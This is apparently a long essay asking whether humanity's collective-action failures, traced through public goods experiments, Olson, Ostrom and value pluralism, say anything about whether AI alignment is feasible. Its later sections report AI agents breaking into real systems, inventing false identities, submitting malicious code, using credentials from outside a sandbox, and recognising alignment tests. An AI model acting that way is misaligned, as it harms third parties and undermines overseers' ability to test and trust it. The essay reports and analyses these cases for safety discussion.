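In the public goods game, each token contributed does as much good as the last. Some real dangers have a tipping point, so a group that does almost enough to avert them may gain nothing. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game with such a point. They put students in 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a fund to protect the climate. A group had to raise €120 by the end, an average of €20 per player. If it fell short, its members risked losing whatever they had kept, with a probability of 90% for ten of the groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest.

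Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one at 50% and none at 10%. Missing the target was not always a failure to cooperate. At a 10% risk, a player who gives nothing keeps €36 on average, while one who pays a fair share keeps €20, so those groups were right not to reach the target. At a 50% risk, both choices leave a player with €20 on average.

The groups facing a 90% risk are more informative. A player who gives nothing keeps €4 on average, while one who gives a fair share keeps a certain €20 if the group reaches €120. If a group is heading for exactly €120, nobody gains by dropping out, so this version is much closer to an assurance problem than to a social dilemma. Half the groups still failed, and the failed groups had raised €113 on average. They probably failed because many different splits add up to €120 and each player prefers one in which the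 others pay more, so players can easily wait too long for somebody else to make up the difference.

Talking seems to help with this. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a similar game in Australia. If a group missed its target, its members were certain to lose 90% of what they had left. Twice during the game, players proposed a group total and made non-binding pledges of individual contributions. When the target was known to be $120, nine of ten groups reached it. The comparison is rough because the players and stakes differed from those in the 2008 game.

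These players knew the threshold for avoiding catastrophe. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players are unsure of it. Those groups almost always failed to avoid the catastrophe, while groups that knew the threshold usually succeeded, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg then varied how uncertain players were about the threshold for avoiding a loss. In Hurlstone and colleagues' account of the rules, each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player, and if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, 80% of groups reached it, but when they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, no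 group avoided the loss.

The payoffs explain why. If a group knows the threshold and needs one more chip, whoever buys it spends €1 and saves €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and every chip also pays 5 cents, so the buyer gets back 20 cents per euro while the group of ten gets back €2. This meets the condition for a social dilemma, with *a* = 0.2 and *n* × *a* = 2. Trusting the others to contribute is no longer enough to make buying worthwhile when the threshold is uncertain.

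By the same arithmetic, if the threshold is between 140 and 160, a chip reduces the risk by about five points and returns about 80 cents to its buyer, which is still less than it costs. If the threshold is between 145 and 155, a chip returns about €1.55, so the game is an assurance problem again. The results match this well, as no group avoided the loss when the range was 140 to 160, but 40% did when it was 145 to 155. The players had the same goal in both conditions, which differed only in how precisely they knew the threshold.

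Outside the lab, information tends to arrive late, after a group has got used to doing too little. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore started some groups with a very uncertain target, anywhere from $0 to $240, and narrowed the range halfway through. Had the target been $120, 30% of groups would have reached it with no new information, 40% after a vague warning and 70% after a precise one. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% may be due to chance. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that in earlier experiments with uncertain thresholds, players pledged less than they proposed and then paid less than they pledged, much as governments have done on emissions.

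### Olson on large groups

Before the 1960s, political scientists generally assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that self-interested people in a large group would not, unless somebody forced them to contribute or gave them a selective incentive. A selective incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. For example, a trade union cannot exclude non-members from a general pay rise, but it can reserve its strike pay and legal help for members.

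The public goods game shows why group size could matter. Suppose the project multiplies every token by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all the players. With four players, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each token. With 40, that falls to 0.04, and with four million, to almost nothing. The Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) describes an industry of two large firms that would gain equally from a government subsidy. Each firm receives half of whatever lobbying achieves, so either firm would profit from lobbying alone if the total gain were more than twice the cost. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the gain would have to be more than a thousand times the cost.

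In 1988, the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell objected that empirical studies often find that larger groups do better. Larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them. The disagreement depends partly on the kind of good. Each firm's share of a fixed subsidy shrinks as more firms split it, but clean air doesn't run short when more people breathe it. If every token contributed still returned 0.4 to each player in a group of 40, any three players who contributed equally would each get back 1.2 tokens for every one they put in, even if the other 37 contributed nothing. Adding members makes it more likely that the group includes three willing people, without reducing what those three get back.

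Olson's point still holds for goods that require nearly everyone's help, such as a stable climate. It is much weaker for goods that a few keen members can supply to everyone else, such as a vaccine, whose inventors do not need help from most of the people it protects.

### Ostrom on communities that succeed

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote that Olson's argument had become known as the "zero contribution thesis", and she spent much of her career looking for cases where it was false. She studied communities that share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal, where each person can gain by taking too much but everyone suffers if they all do.

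Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had such a problem around 1970, when they were fighting over the best spots. After about a decade of trial and error, they had a system in which they listed the usable fishing spots, drew lots for them each September, and then moved along the coast by one spot every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. The system needed hardly any policing, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there at dawn and would notice anyone who had taken it.

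In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight features that lasting arrangements of this kind tend to share. The resource has clear boundaries and a clear set of users. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more. Most users have a say in changing the rules. The users themselves, or people who answer to them, monitor the resource and its use. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. Users can settle disputes locally at little expense. The government lets the users organise. Large systems are made up of smaller ones that each handle what they can.

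Several of these features work like changes to the token game. Monitoring and penalties reduce what a free rider can gain, while a say in making the rules and a clear list of members give each person reason to expect others to comply. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found good support for the list as a whole. Long-lived communities are easier to study than ones that collapsed long ago, though, and Ostrom's own book describes several that failed.

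In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) also reports that letting people talk in experiments reduces overuse of a shared resource and raises joint earnings, even though nothing they say is binding and standard theory predicts no effect. She cites large studies of Nepalese irrigation and of forests around the world that contradict the idea that governments always manage resources better than their users do. Olson expected large groups to need coercion, and the communities Ostrom describes do use it, but they mostly impose it on themselves.

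It is unclear how far this applies to the whole world. Most of these communities are small, their members meet often, and many are under a government that at least does not interfere. Ostrom thought that action at many levels could help with climate change too. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (2022) tested a small version of that idea with groups of nine, which had to raise €180 either as a single group or divided into three groups of three. The results supported Ostrom, but the players knew the exact target, which Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest is a large advantage.

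### Whose earnings a player counts

mc1soft, the commenter on Jessica Taylor's post, blamed human failure on people optimising at a narrower scope than they value. The token game makes it possible to work out when that mismatch causes failure.

Suppose a player cares equally about s people, including themselves, and ignores everyone else. A contributed token returns 0.4 to each of those people, so the player will contribute if 0.4 × s is above 1. A selfish player (s = 1) keeps everything, and so does a player who cares about one other person, because the two of them together get back only 0.8 of each token. A player who cares about two others will contribute, because the three of them together get back 1.2.

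Suppose the four players are two married couples, and the spouses are devoted to each other but indifferent to the other couple. All four keep their tokens, and each couple goes home with 40 when it could have had 64. None of them is selfish in the usual sense, and loyalty to a spouse may have kept each of them from being generous to strangers.

Weaker concern for everyone would also be enough. In this game, a player will contribute if they value every other player's gain more than half as much as their own. The more valuable the project, the less concern is needed. If it paid out 100 tokens for every one contributed, spread over a very large group, a player would contribute even if they valued others' gains just over 1% as much as their own. So when people fail to supply something worth far more than it costs, narrow concern is probably not the whole explanation. They may also doubt that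 others will act, or that their own share makes any difference.

The game also explains some apparent hypocrisy. All four players, including the selfish ones, can honestly say they want everyone to contribute, because each would then earn 32 tokens instead of 20. They would also vote for a rule that forced all four to contribute. But each player controls only their own 20 tokens, so none can choose between 32 for everyone and 20 for everyone. A person who votes for a carbon tax and drives to work in the meantime is in the same position.

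How much damage a few bad people do to a group depends on the group's rules. In the comments on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, one reader blames narcissists and psychopaths, and another puts them at roughly 2 to 4% of the population. A model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Fehr and Gächter cite, partly supports the first reader, since it shows that a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating. But in the same model, once players can punish one another, even a fair-minded minority can get everyone to cooperate.

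So a group can end up with an outcome that every member dislikes, even though none of them has values that anyone would call bad. The problem is the incentives between them. Broader concern for others would also solve it, and a strict moralist may insist that lacking such concern is a defect in each player. But changing the incentives can work without changing the people. The four partners who went from contributing nothing to contributing everything kept the same values and scope throughout. mc1soft's prediction that entities alike in values and scope will produce similar results therefore needs the further condition that they face the same rules.

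Fehr and Gächter supplied the punishment stage in their experiment, but in real life people have to set up punishment themselves. Making and enforcing rules takes effort and benefits the whole group, so each member would prefer to leave it to someone else. The students paid to punish anyway, apparently because free riders made them angry, and the fishers of Alanya worked out their own rules over ten years. Countries have sometimes created ways to enforce agreements too, as when they wrote trade restrictions into the Montreal Protocol. But no country has to join a treaty that would punish it, and the Paris Agreement has no penalty for missing a target.

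## What collective human failure can show about a designed AI

People who predict that AI alignment will fail because humanity has failed are using humanity as the reference class for a designed machine. They could have picked others. An AI system is engineered, like a bridge, and most bridges stand up. It takes instructions, like an employee, and most employees do roughly what their employers ask. A very capable AI would also be a powerful newcomer among weaker beings, as humans once were among other large animals, many of which died out after humans arrived. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts, so anyone who chooses humanity has to explain why it is the right reference class.

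### Whether humanity is an agent

An aligned AI would be a single system that acts on certain values, so for humanity to be a precedent, it should also be an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) says that an agent must have beliefs about how things are, have desires or goals, and be able to act on its beliefs in pursuit of its goals. For example, a person believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Organised groups such as firms, courts and states can also meet these conditions.

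Saying that a company wants higher profits may be more than a figure of speech. List argues that economists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as agents, any more than physicists can explain falling objects without gravity. If the best explanation of something's behaviour gives it goals, that is a provisional reason to think it has them. By this test, the pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent. Villagers who cooperate to provide a public good are not necessarily one either, because each villager still acts individually. But a firm can behave like an agent even when its members quarrel bitterly about its direction.

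Treating humanity as a single agent predicts its behavior badly. Governments signed the first global climate treaty in 1992. Anyone who then treated humanity as one agent that wanted a stable climate would have predicted falling emissions, but fossil emissions have since risen by well over half. Treating each government, company and household as an agent with its own costs gives much better predictions, and adding humanity as another agent improves them very little.

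Humanity has something like beliefs about the climate, in the scientific summaries that governments approve line by line, and something like a goal, in the Paris temperature limit. It mostly lacks the ability to act on them, since nobody can order the world's power stations to close. It had more of that ability with smallpox, because the World Health Organization had a budget, a staff and a mandate. So the climate record shows many agents with no organisation strong enough to act for all of them, rather than a single agent failing to act on its values.

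Some philosophers doubt that even organised groups are agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people come to share intentions. If the doubters are right, humanity is not an agent either, and the comparison with a single AI is even weaker.

Firms may be a better precedent. List suggests viewing group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, and a company is artificial, with a purpose its founders write down. He also remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. People who cannot agree on how to share the cost of a sea wall can therefore still form an organisation that pursues one goal steadily for decades. This counts against the idea that whatever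 humans build must inherit their inability to act together. It is less reassuring about which goals their creations will pursue, since a firm can be very good at making money while poisoning a river.

### How far the evidence should change anyone's mind

Even a poor precedent might carry some information. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much. Let A be the claim that people can align a designed AI, and F the observation that humanity fails to act on its shared goals. The probability of A once F is known is

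P(A given F) = P(F given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(F given A) × P(A) + P(F given not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that alignment is feasible. They think collective failure had a probability of 0.95 if alignment is feasible and 0.99 if it isn't. Their new belief is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.495), or 49%, so the record of war and broken climate pledges has lowered it by one percentage point. If they instead think failure had a probability of only 0.50 if alignment is feasible, their belief falls to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.495), or 34%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

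| Belief before | Belief after, if failure had probability 0.95 were alignment feasible | Belief after, if it had probability 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 49% | 34% |
| 90% | 89.6% | 82% |

Human failure therefore counts against alignment only if it would be surprising in a world where alignment is feasible. For a person's confidence that alignment is feasible to fall from 50% to 10%, they would have to give human failure a probability of about 0.11 in such a world. That means believing that if engineers could align a machine, humanity would almost certainly have secured peace and a stable climate already.

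Collective human failure was likely whether or not alignment is feasible, so 0.95 seems much closer to the truth than 0.50. A figure as low as 0.50 requires some link between human failure and the feasibility of alignment, and the best candidate is probably education. Parents, schools and religions have spent thousands of years trying to teach people to care about strangers. If it were easy to put values into minds, they might have succeeded, and the world might be more peaceful. This argument has some force, but parents, unlike AI developers, have never been able to look inside a child's head or start again with a fresh copy. The public goods game also shows that groups can fail because of the incentives between their members, even when none of them has bad values.

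Under the first set of numbers, humanity had a 5% chance of success if alignment is feasible and a 1% chance if it isn't. A world that kept all its promises would therefore have raised the 50% belief to 83%. Failure can't move the belief very far, because everyone should have expected it whether or not alignment is feasible. The argument feels stronger than it is because people naturally assume that if success would have been strong evidence for alignment, failure must be strong evidence against it.

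It is also easy to count the same evidence more than once. Someone who applies the 0.50 figure to war, then again to climate, poverty and seven other failures, will go from 50% to about 0.1%. That is correct only if, once one knows whether alignment is feasible, each failure is independent of the rest. The failures plainly aren't independent, because the same few difficulties with cost, trust and enforcement recur in most of them, so the tenth adds little evidence to the first nine.

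### Whether humans are special

People differ from a designed AI in several ways that matter to mc1soft's argument on LessWrong, which assumes that nothing about humans is special. Some of these differences make the AI look easier to align.

An AI developer decides what a model learns from and what behaviour training will reward, and can change both if the result is bad, whereas nobody chose what evolution would produce. Evolution also led people to favour their children and relatives over everyone else, which accounts for much of the narrow scope in mc1soft's argument. A model has no family, and its training need not give it anything similar.

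Developers can also examine what a model has done far more thoroughly than anyone can examine a person or the private deliberations of a government. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

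Developers have less control than this suggests, though. Choosing the training doesn't mean choosing the result, because training rewards behaviour without revealing what inside the model produced it. An earlier Anthropic search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and was found only in August.

An agent can also have a narrow scope of concern without having a family to favour. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents and had given them internet access. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented false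 identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic judged this behaviour severe. The model seems to have given far too little weight to anyone outside its task.

Other differences make the AI's case look harder. Most people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that this is because early humans needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of other people's. As a result, imagining another person's pain hurt a little. An AI does not have a human body or start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain from the outside. It could become very good at predicting when people hurt without minding that they do.

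Society restrains people as well. A bookkeeper tempted to steal may think of prison, or of what her sister would say. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that AI systems are not yet subject to the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. As a partial substitute, List suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or somebody else has accepted liability for what they do. People are also roughly equal in power, so almost everyone needs the goodwill of others, but a much more capable AI might not need it.

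A pessimist can argue that if people fail even with empathy, police and a need for each other's help, a machine without them will do worse. An optimist can argue that people fail because of family loyalties and fixed natures that a machine doesn't have. Both arguments depend on claims about what causes or restrains human failure, because the fact that humanity fails is compatible with either conclusion.

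### Individuals who come to care

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope used humans as evidence for almost the opposite purpose, looking at individuals rather than humanity and at cases where things go right. Some people care about diamonds, many care about their dogs, and some care deeply about strangers. A person's genes cannot contain a description of a dog that won't be born for another thirty years, so something about how the brain learns during a lifetime must produce the attachment. Nobody knows exactly how this happens, but because it does happen, an explanation must exist, whereas many of the idealised problems that alignment theorists set themselves may have no solution.

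Turner and Pope illustrate this with a story about an alien visitor. The alien says that its people solved alignment some time ago but can't remember how, and it leaves behind a few billion of the computers they trained, some of which share the listener's values. Any sensible researcher would drop all other work to study these computers, which stand for human beings.

They want to find the mechanism by which people learn to care, so that engineers could adapt it. They explicitly reject the inference that AI systems will learn to care because people often do. No bird can lift a ton, but people who understood how wings work built aircraft that can. Someone who had only counted the birds that could carry a passenger would have concluded that passenger flight was impossible, so if this reasoning is right, it also counts against extrapolating from human failure.

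In the discussion of their essay, defenders of the approach pointed out that people vary widely. Finding the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, or ten yes-or-no choices, and that person may be far kinder than average. So fairly small differences in how a mind develops might make it care much more. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the same variation as a bad sign, because an engineer needs a process that gives the same result every time. The two views are compatible, since the variation suggests both that minds much better than average are possible and that the process that makes human minds is unreliable.

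A more awkward objection is that humans may not have hit any target, because evolution wasn't aiming at kindness. People single it out afterwards because they value it. Turner and Pope can reply that they need only the fact that caring exists, whether or not anything aimed at it. But an engineer has to produce a particular kind of caring chosen in advance, and the human precedent is much less helpful for that.

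Not everyone thinks human trustworthiness is worth analysing. *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a LessWrong post, criticises people for proposing to put humans in charge of AI without asking why anyone trusts some humans in the first place. A commenter replies that nobody proposes children or chimpanzees as supervisors, and that there is a huge gap between the instincts people start with and the judgement supervision requires.

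In *An Amicable Ape*, the more hopeful second series, NonZeroSumJames concludes that no other animal is as capable as people of living in harmony with other animals, when they are inclined to. The series begins on safari in Tanzania. The guide praised the harmony of nature, but a tsetse fly bit NonZeroSumJames, a lioness ate a zebra, and giraffes were ready to bolt from tourists who only wanted to be near them. People, by contrast, like to make friends with other species. They give toy bears to children, and parents take it as a sign that something is wrong when a child enjoys hurting animals.

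That last condition is important. The essay mentions the meat industry and the large animals that died out after people arrived, but defers further discussion of the danger that well-aligned groups pose to outsiders. People's treatment of animals is also one of the few cases in which a much more capable species has had weaker ones in its power. Some people become vegans and many more love their cats, but most eat meat from farms they would rather not see. This is evidence that concern for the weak can arise, but it gives little reason to think such concern is reliable.

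Yudkowsky and Soares think that even this much concern was largely an accident. They argue that friendship is left over from the need for allies in a tribe, and that it spread into general goodwill because of the stage human brains had reached when evolution took a shortcut. Intelligent aliens might instead have developed precise instincts about kinship, caring twice as much for one relative as for another and not at all for strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares see accidents in culture too. They credit Christian universalism, the belief that all people are equal before God, with a real part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that humanity was bound to reach the same conclusion without it. Raising an AI like a child would therefore not be enough, because a different kind of mind would respond differently to the same upbringing.

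Like Geoffrey Hinton's account of tribalism, this counts against both mc1soft's assumption and optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it and remain just as pessimistic, since a machine that lacks tribal hatred may also lack any concern for people. Their pessimism doesn't depend on humanity's failure to cooperate. They think many decades of research and unlimited retries would make the problem more solvable, and they worry because nobody has either.

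Their disagreement with Turner and Pope is about how much of human biology, upbringing and culture caring requires. Engineers may be able to reproduce what caring requires if that is only a few general features of learning, but probably not if it includes a primate brain, a childhood and several thousand years of debate about souls. More statistics on war and emissions would not help settle this question.

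### How good an aligned AI would have to be

Arguments from human failure often leave unclear what an AI would have to do to count as aligned. If it must act perfectly on good values in every situation, then people are clearly not aligned, and we don't need the climate record to show it. A more modest standard is the conduct of a decent person, someone who keeps promises and wouldn't break into a neighbour's house to finish a job more quickly. Millions of people meet that standard nearly every day in countries that miss their climate targets, so collective failure is no evidence that an AI couldn't meet it too.

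Yudkowsky and Soares use an even lower bar. Their claim that "alignment is hard" means that it is hard to build a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) that doesn't kill everyone. They argue that alignment is meaningful even though people want different things, since a large majority would choose not to have all life on Earth die.

The decent-person standard has a weakness too, because decent people are decent mostly in conditions they are used to. The researcher Wei Dai has argued since 2018 that humans have the same kind of safety problems as machine-learning systems. An image classifier that works well on ordinary photographs can make absurd mistakes on unusual ones, or on images altered to fool it. Human moral judgement also developed in a narrow range of situations. Dai gives the example of someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures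 that seem to be conscious. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first, or if identical creatures exist in another copy? Few people have instincts they could trust here. Cults and extremist movements may be the human equivalent of altered images, since they exploit persuasive but wrong arguments.

Others replied that people have protections that image classifiers lack. People can notice that a situation is strange and stop to think, and gut feeling can keep them from acting on a grand theory that calls for killing. Dai accepts that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but doubts that this would protect people from a very capable persuader, and adds that the two sometimes go wrong together.

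Dai reasons in the opposite direction from mc1soft, starting with known faults in machines and looking for them in people. Dai also concludes that aligning an AI with a person may not make the result safe, rather than that it cannot be done. An AI that faithfully serves someone's wishes will also serve the bad judgements they make when technology puts them in unfamiliar situations. Dai sees AI as a possible remedy too, if designers can build systems that are safer than people or that help people to think more carefully.

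Even rare lapses become serious at scale. If a model acts badly in one task out of a million and carries out a billion tasks a day, it will act badly a thousand times a day. That failure rate would be exceptionally low for a person, but a system that people rely on everywhere needs to be more dependable than a decent person, at least about the worst things it could do.

Carlsmith argues that this may still be achievable, because the demand is narrow. An AI that used enormous power to pursue its own picture of the best long-term future would need that picture to be almost exactly right, because even small flaws could be disastrous. Carlsmith would rather avoid building such a system and aim for an AI that follows instructions and reliably rejects any opportunity to go rogue, such as escaping its developers' control. This behavior depends much more on how the AI regards certain actions than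 on what future it wants, so there is more room for error. Similarly, image classifiers don't see as people do, and odd images that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, but many are still dependable enough for practical use.

Carlsmith also admits that strange motivations make an AI harder to predict in new situations, and that an AI with even some long-term aims might find a harmful plan that technically breaks none of its rules. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to refuse power over people, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. Whether it works depends on how models behave when they have the chance to misbehave, which researchers can partly test.

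### What direct tests of models add

The most relevant evidence about AI systems comes from AI systems themselves. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a model that Anthropic released in November 2026. Testers deliberately weakened a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else, and put the model in it. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

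Human behaviour rarely changes this much in five months unless the rules people live under change. The drop supports the optimist's point that developers can find a fault in a model and train much of it away. It doesn't show that they have removed the cause of the fault, and 3.1% is still far too high for a system with access to anything important.

The more serious difficulty is that the model may have known it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects this may change its behavior, as a driver slows down on seeing a police car, so the test may reveal little about how the model normally behaves.

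Bayes' theorem applies to this problem too. Suppose a tester thinks a model is 50% likely to behave well outside tests, and that a well-behaved model would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If a badly behaved model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the tester's estimate to 83%. If a badly behaved model would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a test which a bad model can recognise may be as uninformative as the history of human failure, because in both cases the result was likely either way.

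A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, and if it does, it may not always behave better. In all four of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, it was connected to the real internet, and it broke into other people's systems. A model that believes nothing is real may take less care, as people do in a video game. The 96% figure therefore makes the 3.1% figure harder to interpret, but it doesn't show whether 3.1% is too high or too low.

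Tests have failed to give enough warning at least once. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The false identities and malicious code in AISI's evaluation appeared about a month later. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from the newest model is still low, but complains that such ratings come down to "vibes" once the company has gathered its data.

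Monitoring a model in use could catch some of what tests miss, but monitoring is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that "alignment is not solved", and find that many of the properties that let one system catch another's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

All these findings can change a forecast more than the human record can, because they concern the systems in question and could easily have come out differently. A 39% failure rate for Mythos 5.2 would have been bad news, and the finding that it so often suspects it is being tested is bad news too. People still need a reference class to guess about future systems that nobody can test yet. Today's models are a much closer one than humanity, though the case of Mythos 5 shows that even a model's own test results can mislead.

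Tests of this kind rely on agreement about what counts as bad behaviour. Almost everyone accepts that a model shouldn't use credentials without permission. There is no comparable test of whether a model correctly weighs cheap fuel against a stable climate, or a daughter's freedom against her duty to her parents, because people disagree about the right answer.

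## The objection that humans hold conflicting value traditions

The argument from human failure assumes that humanity has one set of values and does not act on it. One objection is that no such set exists. People belong to different value traditions, lasting bodies of moral thought and practice such as Confucian, Islamic or liberal ethics. Each tradition has its own standards for what counts as a good reason. Humanity's apparent failure to act on its values may therefore be several groups acting on different values.

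In 2019, for example, protesters blocked the road up Mauna Kea, a mountain in Hawaii, to stop a giant telescope from being built. Many Native Hawaiians regard the summit as sacred, and astronomers regard it as one of the best places on Earth to observe the sky. Both sides acted roughly in line with their values, so it would be wrong to count the blockade as another failure to cooperate.

If the objection is right, the record of war and broken promises is weaker evidence against humanity than pessimists think, because a group cannot fail at a goal it never had. But the objection also makes the problem harder for AI developers. They could allow for weakness or poor organisation by aiming at what people would do without those limits, but if people want incompatible things, an AI that serves one tradition well will act against another.

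### Goods that conflict with each other

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that people in most times and places have shared the same central values, but that these values conflict with one another. His 1994 credo, *A Message to the 21st Century*, lists liberty, security, equality, happiness, justice and knowledge among the things people have always wanted. Complete liberty is incompatible with complete equality because it would leave the strong free to prey on the weak. Justice is not fully compatible with mercy. Knowledge does not always bring happiness, as when a patient learns that an illness is incurable. Berlin adds that not everyone wants peace, since some people have sought glory in battle.

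In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin calls a world in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". He argues that values can clash even within one person, and that such a clash doesn't mean one of them must be false. He holds that there are many real goods, and that choosing between them can mean losing something permanently.

If Berlin is right that people's values can't all be fully realized together, part of the charge against humanity is unfair. A pollster who asks about one value at a time will find majorities for both liberty and equality, and will find the country short of both, whatever its government does. But people may still have less than they could. A country that goes through ten years of civil war usually ends up with less liberty, equality and security than it could have had, and Berlin's argument doesn't excuse that.

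His remedy was compromise, giving up some liberty for some equality and some justice for some compassion. He blamed the worst crimes of the twentieth century on the belief that the central questions of life have one true answer, since people who are sure they have found it will think any sacrifice justified. He had Lenin in mind, among others. Giving a very powerful AI a single ideal to realise would carry a similar risk.

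### Rival standards of reasoning

Berlin thought people mostly share their values and have to bargain over how much of each to have. Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, thought the disagreement went deeper. *Moral debate per Alasdair MacIntyre* (2020) quotes his account of modern moral arguments from *After Virtue* (1981). He held that the arguments on each side are logically valid but start from premises that use quite different moral concepts, and that nobody has a rational way to weigh one premise against another.

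One of his examples is war. Some people argue that a just war must spare civilians, that no modern war can do so, and that everyone should therefore be a pacifist. Others argue that only a strong deterrent keeps the peace, so a country must arm itself and be willing to fight. Still others condemn wars between great powers but think oppressed peoples may fight to free themselves. All of them could honestly tell a pollster that they want a peaceful world.

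In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argued that standards of good reasoning come from traditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he concluded that there are "rationalities rather than rationality" and "justices rather than justice". Liberals had hoped to escape tradition by finding principles that any rational person would accept. They never agreed on those principles, and in MacIntyre's view liberalism became one more tradition.

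In extracts from the book on the Mars Hill Audio website, MacIntyre compares readers of the *New York Times* with evangelical congregations. The readers think the congregations unenlightened, while the congregations see the readers as another community of faith that doesn't recognise itself as one. MacIntyre also complains that modern politics disguises fundamental disagreement with "a rhetoric of consensus". That is a reason to be careful with stated values, especially those in documents that every government has signed.

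Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to switch off a patient's life support, and the family's faith forbids it. The doctor weighs suffering against the chance of recovery, while the family asks what God permits. A better scan might change the doctor's mind, but it wouldn't change the family's. The kind of bargain Berlin describes is hard to reach here because the two sides don't agree on what they would be trading.

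MacIntyre's view also challenges the idea of reflective values, because traditions disagree about what counts as careful reflection. Followers of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas hold that whether people recognise the first principles of ethics depends partly on their moral development, so a badly brought-up person with perfect information and unlimited time might still get them wrong. Many economists, by contrast, would accept that person's considered preferences as they stand.

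MacIntyre did not conclude that every tradition is equally right. Members of a tradition may meet a problem they cannot solve by their own standards, and then find an answer in a rival tradition. Aquinas, who had studied both Augustine's theology and Aristotle's philosophy, used each to expose weaknesses in the other. But MacIntyre thought that traditions were rarely defeated in this way, and such defeats depend on people being willing to learn from a rival.

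Critics say that MacIntyre's account either works only by the standards of his own tradition or contradicts his claim that all standards belong to some tradition. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) argues that these critics are mistaken. MacIntyre also held that Confucian and Aristotelian ethics, although they agree about some virtues, have no common measure. *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle* (Sim, 2009) disputes this.

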